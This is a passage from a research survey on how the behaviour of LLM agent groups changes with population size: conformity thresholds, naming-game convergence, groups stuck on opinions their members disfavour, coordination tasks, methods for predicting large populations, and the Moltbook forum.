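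The comparison with humans is weak because nobody gave the task to people. The human point on the chart is Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. Keeping up 200 relationships takes memory and time, but choosing between k and z involves no relationships. People can also agree on a convention in much larger groups, as millions of drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. The trend line is based on only a few models, and the preprint's claim that critical size grows "exponentially" with capability became "rapidly" in the abstract of the final version.

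Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, adds that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, none of which the agents had. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Does the limit come from reading a long list?

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that β declines in larger groups because of the social wording of the prompt, not because the models can't tell which side is larger. They asked the same models which letter appeared most often in a sequence. With 501 letters and splits between 40–60 and 60–40, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore found the majority at least as well as models that followed majorities far more closely. Accuracy fell little, if at all, as the sequences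 got longer.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, concluded instead that the critical size measures how well a model picks out a narrow majority in a long list. Itkin measured β for six models with the same prompt. Agents reliably joined a 75–25 majority however long the list was, but some models responded less to narrow majorities as the list grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the total for each side along with the list, its β stopped falling. The totals also made the prompt slightly longer, which Itkin didn't control for separately.

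These results conflict less than they seem to. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers didn't get worse with length, which agrees with the earlier counting test. GPT-4o can apparently find a narrow majority when asked for it, but detects one less reliably when asked which opinion it supports. A designer who wants a large group of such agents to agree could therefore give them the totals.

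| Model | Release | β as the group grows | Size at which β falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | too high to measure, no decline | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | too high to measure, no decline | none |
| DeepSeek's chat model | version offered in 2026 | steady at about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | slow decline | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | decline | about 1,600 |
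| GPT-4o | 2024 | decline | about 900 |

Itkin's limit of 900 for GPT-4o is much higher than De Marzo's 80, partly because De Marzo and colleagues look for the loss of unanimity, while Itkin looks for the loss of any lasting majority. Itkin's method also overestimates β in small groups, and Itkin doesn't claim that the absolute sizes are accurate.

The definition matters most for DeepSeek's model. Its β never falls below 1, so by Itkin's definition it has no limit on group size. But a β of 1.9 is enough for unanimity only up to about 45 agents. In a larger group, nearly 3% of agents would disagree with the majority at any moment.

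### Agents that meet in pairs

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game similar to the one Centola and colleagues ran with people. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including the words picked and the result. The agents never learn that they belong to a group, according to NERDS (2026), a co-author's research group.

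Running a language model for thousands of agents would take a lot of computation, so Flint and colleagues simulated the agents with a lookup table. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For each one, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the table and draws a word at random with those probabilities. In smaller groups, the results closely matched those from running the models directly.

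They used four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and 11 pairs of words with known social associations, such as "his" and "her". Larger groups were more predictable in every case. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African" as a label, a single agent had no preference. Groups of different sizes settled on "African" in these shares of 100,000 runs:

| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
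|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending on "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

The figure for three agents was 63% in Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and the others were the same. In a group of three, one lucky match fills most of the group's memories with the same word, and the rest of the group soon adopts it. In a group of 1,000, early chance matches average out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to mixed memories decides the result.

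The group size at which the result became certain varied widely. Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" always settled on the same word, even in groups of two, while QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White" could still settle on either word in groups of nearly 10,000. The winning word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference.

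### How a group can reverse its members' preference

Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none, as with "African". It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

A simplified version of the game shows how this can happen. Suppose agents remember only their last meeting. At first, each says A with a probability of 60%. After a match, an agent repeats the matching word, and after a mismatch it says B with a probability of 60%. In a very large population where a share a says A, an agent has just matched on A with probability a² and has just had a mismatch with probability 2a(1 − a). The share saying A in the next round is then:

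a² + 0.4 × 2a(1 − a) = 0.8a + 0.2a²

In the large population, the share of agents saying A falls from 60% to 50% after two rounds, 35% after five and 16% after ten, and eventually reaches zero. With only two agents, A still wins 51% of the time, because there is a 36% chance that both say A at the start and never change. First preferences therefore matter most in the pair, while the way agents respond to a mismatch decides the result in the large population.

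Flint and colleagues do the same calculation for all 1,365 memories. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that lose memory k after a new meeting, and the double sum counts agents that gain it. The population is at rest when the two balance, as they do when every memory contains only the same word, so each word has its own resting state. In most cases, either only the favoured word's state was stable, or both were stable but populations that started with empty memories ended in the favoured word's state.

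The equation doesn't include the population size, N, and it always predicts the same winner. The simulations matched this prediction once the population was large enough for chance not to matter.

The experiment leaves out much of what real agents do. All agents in a group ran the same model, any two could meet, and they had only two words to choose from. In a richer version, agents gave short reasons for their choices, and larger groups were again more predictable. Flint and colleagues haven't established whether reversals also occur in that version. They use "misalignment" to mean only a gap between what a group chooses and what its members would choose alone, and such a gap need not be harmful.

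### Why size breaks agreement in one experiment and settles it in the other

Both experiments used GPT-4o. Agents that saw a list couldn't reliably reach unanimity in groups of more than about 80, but when agents met in pairs, all 1,000 settled on the same word in every run. The difference must therefore come mainly from the design of the experiments.

| | Lists | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Every other agent's current choice | Words from its own last five meetings |
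| Memory | None | Five meetings |
| Reward | None | +100 for a match, −50 for a mismatch |
| The model's bias towards one option | Cancelled by swapping labels | Left in |
| Effect of growth on what an agent reads | The list gets longer | None |
| Main question | Does everyone agree? | Which word wins? |

The table helps to separate two effects of growth. One is that each agent may have more to read. In a group of 1,000, an agent that sees a list has to find the majority among 999 entries, but an agent that plays the naming game in pairs reads records of at most five meetings. Long lists therefore can't cause a decline in β in the naming game.

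The other effect is that luck averages out, which happens in both experiments but with opposite results. Agents that see a list reconsider from scratch each time, and each has a small chance of dissenting, so the group is unanimous only when nobody happens to dissent, which is extremely rare in a large group. Agents that meet in pairs end up with memories full of the winning word, so they keep repeating it and stay unanimous. For them, luck matters mainly at the start, when it can let the less favoured word win, and a large group rules that out.

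Two naming-game results also look more like the list experiment. Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", or between "old" and "young", often agreed in small groups but not in large ones. For "less" and "more", neither unanimous state is stable under the mean-field equation, so a population that comes close to agreement drifts away again. Small groups can still reach agreement by chance.

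Rewards and memory might matter too, but neither team changed one feature at a time. A useful test would be to give the list agents a memory, or the paired agents a tally of the whole population.

### Groups that start on the wrong side

Real opinions are less arbitrary than k and z, and models have preferences about them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list experiment with nine models released in 2024 and 2025 and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They added a bias, h, to the adoption curve:

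P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

A bias h of 0.2 pulls an agent as strongly as a 60–40 majority. When β is 2, an agent with this bias that faces an even split chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up mostly on that side. But if 90% of the group starts on the other side, the majority outweighs the bias, and the group settles with about 94% holding the opinion that its members like less. A majority can persist despite a bias of up to 0.27 when β is 2, and up to 0.43 when β is 3.

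In one experiment, 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification, but groups that started 90% in favour of sex classification almost always stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every group moved to renewable energy, whatever its starting split. According to the fitted values of β and h, groups could get stuck on the opinion they disfavoured for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

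Temporary pressure can have the same effect. After 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 and later left, the group kept the opinion on gender that they had pushed it towards. On renewable energy, it returned to its original opinion even after 225 such agents had joined and left.

The main experiments all used 50 regular agents. A test of group size measured the adoption curve for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, using three pairs of opinions. As the group grew, the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. This is the opposite of the earlier result with k and z, and it fits Itkin's finding that some newer models lose nothing as the list gets longer.

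A larger group is therefore at least as likely to get stuck, and it stays stuck for longer even if β and h don't change. In the Curie–Weiss model with β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group of 50 would usually escape within about a hundred rounds, while a group of 500 would need billions. Each round has an average of one update per agent.

The agents had to answer immediately with one of the two opinions, and the researchers turned off or minimised the reasoning of the models that had it. Changing the wording of the prompt moved some opinion pairs into or out of the range where a group can get stuck. The 100 pairs included pizza and pasta, so a group holding the "wrong" opinion isn't always a safety problem.

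Whether a question has a correct answer also affects how agents' opinions change. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) describes more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. A similar model from statistical physics predicted how each agent's opinion would change, using only the initial opinions. On the mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced the others most, so discussion made the groups more accurate. On the political statements, opinions often shifted to the political right.

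Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models which did well on a simple visual test when tested alone gave wrong answers under peer pressure.

### People and models in a number-guessing task

Some coordination tasks require members of a group to do different things rather than agree. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and language models on one such task. Each player submits a number without communicating with the others, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much.

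The models played the same 18 sessions, with the same targets and group sizes, as people in a 2011 experiment. The table shows the average number of rounds needed to solve a game when players learned the size of the error and the models reasoned before answering. Each game had at most 15 rounds, and unsolved games count as 15.

| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
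| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Larger groups of both people and models generally did worse. If ten players are 30 short of the target and each adds 30, the total overshoots by 270. They would hit the target if each added 3, or if one added 30 and the others added nothing, but they have no way to agree on which to do.

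People partly solved this by keeping the same number for a whole game, which no language-model agent did. The share of people who did so rose from 4% in small groups to 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones, so large groups had fewer players changing their numbers than their size suggests.

The models also overreacted. On average, a group of people corrected 77% of the error in the next round, while a group of agents corrected 139%. At those rates, an error of 100 would shrink to 23, 5 and 1 over three rounds for people, but swing to −39, 15 and −6 for agents. Mixing different models in one group didn't help.

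Training can stop a model from always changing its answer. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number when it gave a sensible reason. Its chance of keeping the number rose from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Groups did best when this chance was intermediate, since a group whose members never change their answers can't correct an error.

The evidence on size is limited because only four of the 18 sessions had ten or more players. The models also sometimes did better than people. When players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, groups of two or three agents running either DeepSeek model took about 6.7 rounds, compared with 9.3 for people.

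### How much of this covers the models of 2026?

Most of these experiments used models that were one to three years old by late 2026.

| Finding | Models from 2023–2025 | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority force falls as a list grows | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 2.0 (2023); Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and 3.3 70B (2024) | Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model, with no fall |
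| Larger groups settle on one word more predictably | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 (2024); QwQ-32B (2025) | None |
| Groups get stuck on the side they disfavour | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B (2024); Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen3 14B and 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini (2025) | None |
| Larger groups are slower to reach a shared total | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024); DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | None |

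Researchers have checked only one of these findings on 2026 models, the weakening of the majority force as groups grow, and it did not hold. We therefore can't infer much about current systems from a limit of 30 or 80 agents. Losing that limit also has a drawback, because agents that follow even a narrow majority at any group size can lock a large group into a bad choice. Models from 2026 probably differ in this respect, as they did in the experiments on cheating.

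Repeating the naming game on a newer model would take fairly little compute, since it needs only 1,365 memories for each pair of words. A model that reasons before it answers would have to give several full answers for each memory, because researchers can't read its final choice from the probabilities of a single word.

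## Can tests on a small group predict a large one?

A system tested with ten agents may later run with thousands, and testing it at full size is often too expensive or slow. According to Itkin, a single run with a thousand language-model agents costs tens of dollars and takes tens of hours, and comparing several sizes requires many runs at each.

Small tests sometimes predict well. Teams of two to five agents, for example, were enough to predict how varied the answers of 30 would be. But *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a case where a small test would have been badly misleading. Language-model agents chose whether to give money to a partner, and could hear reports that the partner had kept an earlier donation. In a group of 8, the reports led agents to punish partners ten times. In a group of 64, agents made 945 decisions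 that a report could have influenced, but they received no reports for any of them.

Researchers have tried four other ways to learn about large populations. Some replace the agents with statistical copies that take little compute to run. Others train or plan with a sample of the agents, simulate the whole population, or observe a population that already exists.

### Replacing agents with statistical copies

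Questions about a whole population rarely depend on the details of one agent's reasoning, so a simple formula can sometimes stand in for the language model. Itkin's procedure has six main steps:

1. Work out what each agent sees, which may be a figure for the whole population, something that its community shares, or only its neighbours.
2. Check that the result of interest depends on how agents behave.
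3. Ask the language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, using the original simulation's prompts.
4. Fit a formula with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers to those decisions.
5. Calculate from the formula how the error should change with population size.
6. Run the simulation at many sizes with the formula in place of the agents, and compare the outcome with the published one.

The main test was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its published results include a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation, and one of −0.92 between unemployment and output. Step 2 ruled out the second correlation because households that toss a coin to decide whether to work produce one of −0.998. This happens because output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many people work.

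To measure the correlation with inflation, Itkin bought 3,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model for $0.44. When the prompt asked the model to reason, 100 copies produced a correlation of −0.67, close to the published figure. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with the same prompt, so the close match was partly luck. With a shorter prompt, the correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, so a small test would have understated it.

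| Published simulation | What the copies reproduced | What they did not |
|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | The link between unemployment and inflation | A stable value for it |
| An epidemic in which agents may stay at home | A flatter epidemic, with several waves when the disease spreads slowly | The strength with which caution levels off |
| Commuters choosing routes | Travel times within 5% of equilibrium | The commuters' reluctance to switch |
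| Smallville, a town of 25 agents | A party invitation that reached 11.4 agents (13 in the original) | A result independent of the assumed friendships, since the number ranged from 7 to 19 |
| TwinMarket, a stock market | Agents that follow trends and one another | Extreme price movements |
| De Marzo and colleagues' choice between two letters | The S-shaped response to a majority | The critical group sizes |

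None of these tests both used the original simulation's language model and matched a published number, so they show that the copies can reproduce a pattern, but not that they can predict an exact number.

Whether the method works depends largely on what agents see. If all of them respond to the same figure, the copies' error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If each community has its own information feed, the error stops shrinking as N grows, and only adding communities reduces it. Giving each community its own average fixes this. These predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions made by models from five companies.

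The method can also fail when agents' responses level off. Suppose an agent works 90% of the time when it sees an average price, 95% when it sees a high one and 70% when it sees a low one. If half the agents see a high price and half a low one, 82.5% work, but a copy that responds to the average predicts 90%. Adding agents doesn't remove this error. Itkin calculated that the error for working decisions would stop shrinking at about 29 agents, and it stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. The error for spending decisions, where the response was nearly linear, should keep shrinking up to about 25,000 agents.

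Copies are also reliable only for prompts like the ones used to fit them. If agents in a large group read long lists, the copies must be fitted on long lists too, because some models follow a majority less closely as the list grows.

### Training with a sample, or with a growing group

A designer can train a policy for a large group using only part of it. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider one coordinator and n similar agents that share a goal, such as robots in a warehouse. Their algorithm learns a policy for the coordinator and only k robots. In the full warehouse, the coordinator picks k robots at random at every step and acts as if they were the whole fleet. Each robot does the same with k − 1 others.

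The reward lost in this way shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, however many robots there are. In simulations, the learned policies improved steadily as k approached n. But the guarantee is weak for small samples. Suppose each robot has two possible situations and two actions, the coordinator has two actions, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. By the published formula, the sample must contain about 1,500 robots before the guaranteed limit on the loss is smaller than the total reward available.

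The theorem also assumes that what happens to a robot depends only on its own situation, its own action and the coordinator. Robots that block one another's way break this assumption, so the method could miss the jams that appear when a warehouse gets crowded. Random samples can also miss rare agents. If one robot in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 30 contains no faulty robot 97% of the time.

In a harder version, robots can't observe one another. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, alternate between improving the coordinator's policy and the robots' policy, holding the other fixed each time. This leads to an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing alone, though the two might still do better by changing together.

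Another approach is to train a small group and enlarge it in stages. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started a simulated survival game with 3 sheep and 2 wolves. They doubled the group by copying every animal, trained it again, and repeated this until there were 24 sheep and 16 wolves. At that size, their sheep earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without these stages.

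Agents that do best in a small group may adapt badly to a larger one. Long and colleagues therefore trained several groups at each stage, combined them to double the group size, and kept the combinations that did best after training at the new size. When they doubled the largest groups without further training, their agents still beat those trained by other methods. But the published scores are relative, so they don't show how much performance fell.

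How well a trained group of language-model agents performs as it grows should depend on the task. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small models with a shared reward, then tested teams of up to 16 without retraining. In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. Teams of eight solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative method.

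Jha and colleagues note that this task should still get harder as a team grows, because errors in passing on information multiply. If each number reaches a given agent correctly 95% of the time, that agent collects all of them 86% of the time in a team of four, 46% in a team of 16 and 0.6% in a team of 100. An error rate that does little harm in a team of four is therefore enough to make a large team fail.

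In the other task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Only one of them had to find it, so larger teams have an advantage even without communicating. Teams that communicated beat the same number of independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) made one to four copies of each of three trained agents, and the larger groups did better on every crafting task.

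### Simulating the whole population

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates social media with up to a million language-model agents. In one experiment, 196 agents discussed whether a writer should risk attempting a great novel or keep writing ordinary ones. The researchers repeated the discussion with 10,000 and then 100,000 extra agents, and asked the original 196 for their advice each time. The advice was more varied in the larger groups, and another language model judged it more helpful.

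In the other experiment, agents commented on false posts, some of which began with one like or one dislike. With 100 agents, the first vote made no measurable difference. With 10,000, posts that began with a dislike attracted clearly more disagreement. The effect might appear only in large groups, or it might have been too small to measure with 100 agents. Repeating the small test a hundred times would help to distinguish these possibilities, because it would collect a similar amount of data without enlarging the group.

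The simulation of a million agents took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active in each of 60 steps, so about 55% of them would never have acted. Far fewer than a million agents therefore took part.

A simulation can have the right number of agents and still predict people's behavior badly. OASIS had an error of about 30% when compared with 198 real cases of information spreading online, and its chains of reposts were too short. Its agents also tended to follow an initial dislike, while people tended to correct it.

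*Agentic Large Language Models* describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave up some accuracy to reach a billion agents, replacing most calls to a language model with a small neural network trained to imitate it. They tested this in a network of 10,000 agents by varying the share of calls replaced from none to all, and opinions followed similar paths each time. The billion-agent results therefore rely on a much smaller test.

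Guan and colleagues also had agents play a trust game, in which one agent sends money to another and hopes to get some back. The difference between younger and older agents became clearer as the population grew, which they describe as a scaling law. But these agents play in pairs, so adding more of them mainly enlarges the sample, which would make the averages more precise even if no agent's behaviour changed.

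Chance has almost no effect on the results with a billion agents. Five simulations of how opinions spread among that many agents, each with different random choices, differed by at most 0.006% of the average. Any errors in the neural network remain, because all the agents share them. The agents also share the 10,000 personal profiles that the simulation drew from.

### Observing Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Its homepage later showed over 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). This let researchers watch a far larger population than most experiments use.

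*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that attention among AI agents was distributed very unevenly, as it is in human forums, although a discussion's upvotes grew more slowly than its number of comments.

Studies disagree on whether the agents influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and that no lasting leaders emerged. They concluded that size and frequent interaction are not enough to create a shared culture. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. Neither study had a comparison group, so agents that seemed to conform might have behaved that way from the start.

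People also controlled much of what happened. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a security breach that revealed about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents claimed at the time. People could also post directly as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. Agents normally wake on a schedule every few hours, so irregular gaps between posts suggest a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing, 54.8% had irregular timing, and the rest fell in between. None of six widely shared episodes, such as the founding of a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

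Timing is an indirect measure of human involvement, since a person can post on a schedule and an agent on an unreliable computer can post irregularly. Timing also had no significant association with signs of human involvement in the text of posts. The best support for the measure comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing were the first to return.

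The number of agents is also a poor measure of how many really took part. Before the platform intervened, four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, which made the commenters equivalent to at most 39 equally active accounts by the formula for agents of unequal size.

Moltbook's growth can't be used to isolate the effect of size, because nobody ran a smaller version under the same conditions. As it grew, it attracted publicity, spam and different kinds of users. The share of accounts with regular timing was 9.2% at the peak before the shutdown and 47.9% just after the shutdown, so a change in behaviour might only reflect a change in who was posting. Comparing communities of different sizes on the same platform, with similar topics and ages, would be a better test.

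### When a small test is informative

Wu and Xiao suggest predicting the effect of growth before running a large group. They break an influence on behaviour into two parts for each route, j, by which information reaches agents:

E(N) = Σ q_j(N) × Δ_j(N) + interactions

E is the total effect in a population of N agents, q is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and Δ is how much the information changes each decision it reaches. Designers can often calculate q from the program's code and measure Δ by questioning one agent at a time.

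In one rule-based simulation, each victim of selfish behaviour told four other agents. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which the agent had a relevant report fell from 75% to 1.3%, and punishment almost disappeared. With a public record, the share stayed near 93% and punishment persisted. Each agent responded to a report in the same way throughout.

The population size at which gossip stops working is proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. In two simulations where these two values differed but their product was the same, gossip stopped working at about 63 agents. An earlier version, in which agents could remember only 20 reports, didn't fit the rule, probably because new reports displaced old ones.

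The wording of a prompt can change Δ. When a prompt stated that five participants had reported a partner, the stated population size had no detectable effect on agents' responses. When it also gave the percentage, agents responded to the percentage. Whether a test shows that growth affects a system may therefore depend on which wording it uses.

A small test is most informative under these conditions:

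- Agents see and do about as much as they would in the large group. Otherwise, the test should supply the difference, for example by showing an agent a list of 1,000 choices.
- The mix of agents is the same, including rare types that a small random sample would probably miss.
- Small chance deviations fade with time, as they must for a mean-field approximation to stay accurate.
- The measure has room to change. Wu and Xiao found that a punishment system seemed useless at every size when they tested it in conditions where cooperation could hardly improve.
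- The test lasts long enough for a slow group to settle.

### A test with three or more sizes

Two sizes can show that something changed, but a straight line fits any two points. A third can show whether the trend continues, levels off or breaks. A reasonable test might use 10, 40 and 160 agents, with 640 held back as a check:

1. Predict the results first, and choose sizes on both sides of any expected threshold. If gossip should fail near 63 agents, a test with 10, 20 and 40 would miss it.
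2. Run two versions at each size. In one, keep each agent's contacts, space and budget fixed. In the other, let them change as they would in real use. If only the second version changes, the cause is probably crowding or the amount that agents have to read, not the number of agents itself.
3. Make at least 30 runs per size, starting half of them from the opposite situation. An outcome that occurs in 10% of runs has only a 4% chance of never appearing in 30.
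4. Include groups without the feature under test, and run all sizes over the same days in random order. One commercial model's rate of giving without any information rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, though its name hadn't changed.
5. Give each agent the same number of turns at every size, then extend some runs to see whether the results still change.
6. Look at individual runs as well as averages, because an average hides whether the results form two separate clusters.

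| Result with 10, 40 and 160 agents | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 20, 10 and 5 points | Chance differences are averaging out | Predict 2.5 points for 640 agents and check |
| Error of 20, 12 and 11 points | The agents share an error that growth can't remove | Look for its source |
| The same score at every size | Size doesn't matter, or the measure can't change | Make the task harder or easier |
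| Agreement of 90%, 70% and 50%, with similar runs at each size | A gradual change | Test 640 agents before extrapolating |
| Agreement near 95% at 10, either 95% or 50% at 40, and near 50% at 160 | A possible change of kind | Add sizes such as 20 and 80 to find where the runs divide |

Results at these sizes can't rule out a change at 1,000 agents. A designer can look for one without running the full group by showing single agents the messages, lists and totals they would see in a group of 1,000. If the agents respond differently, the designer should test that size before using it.
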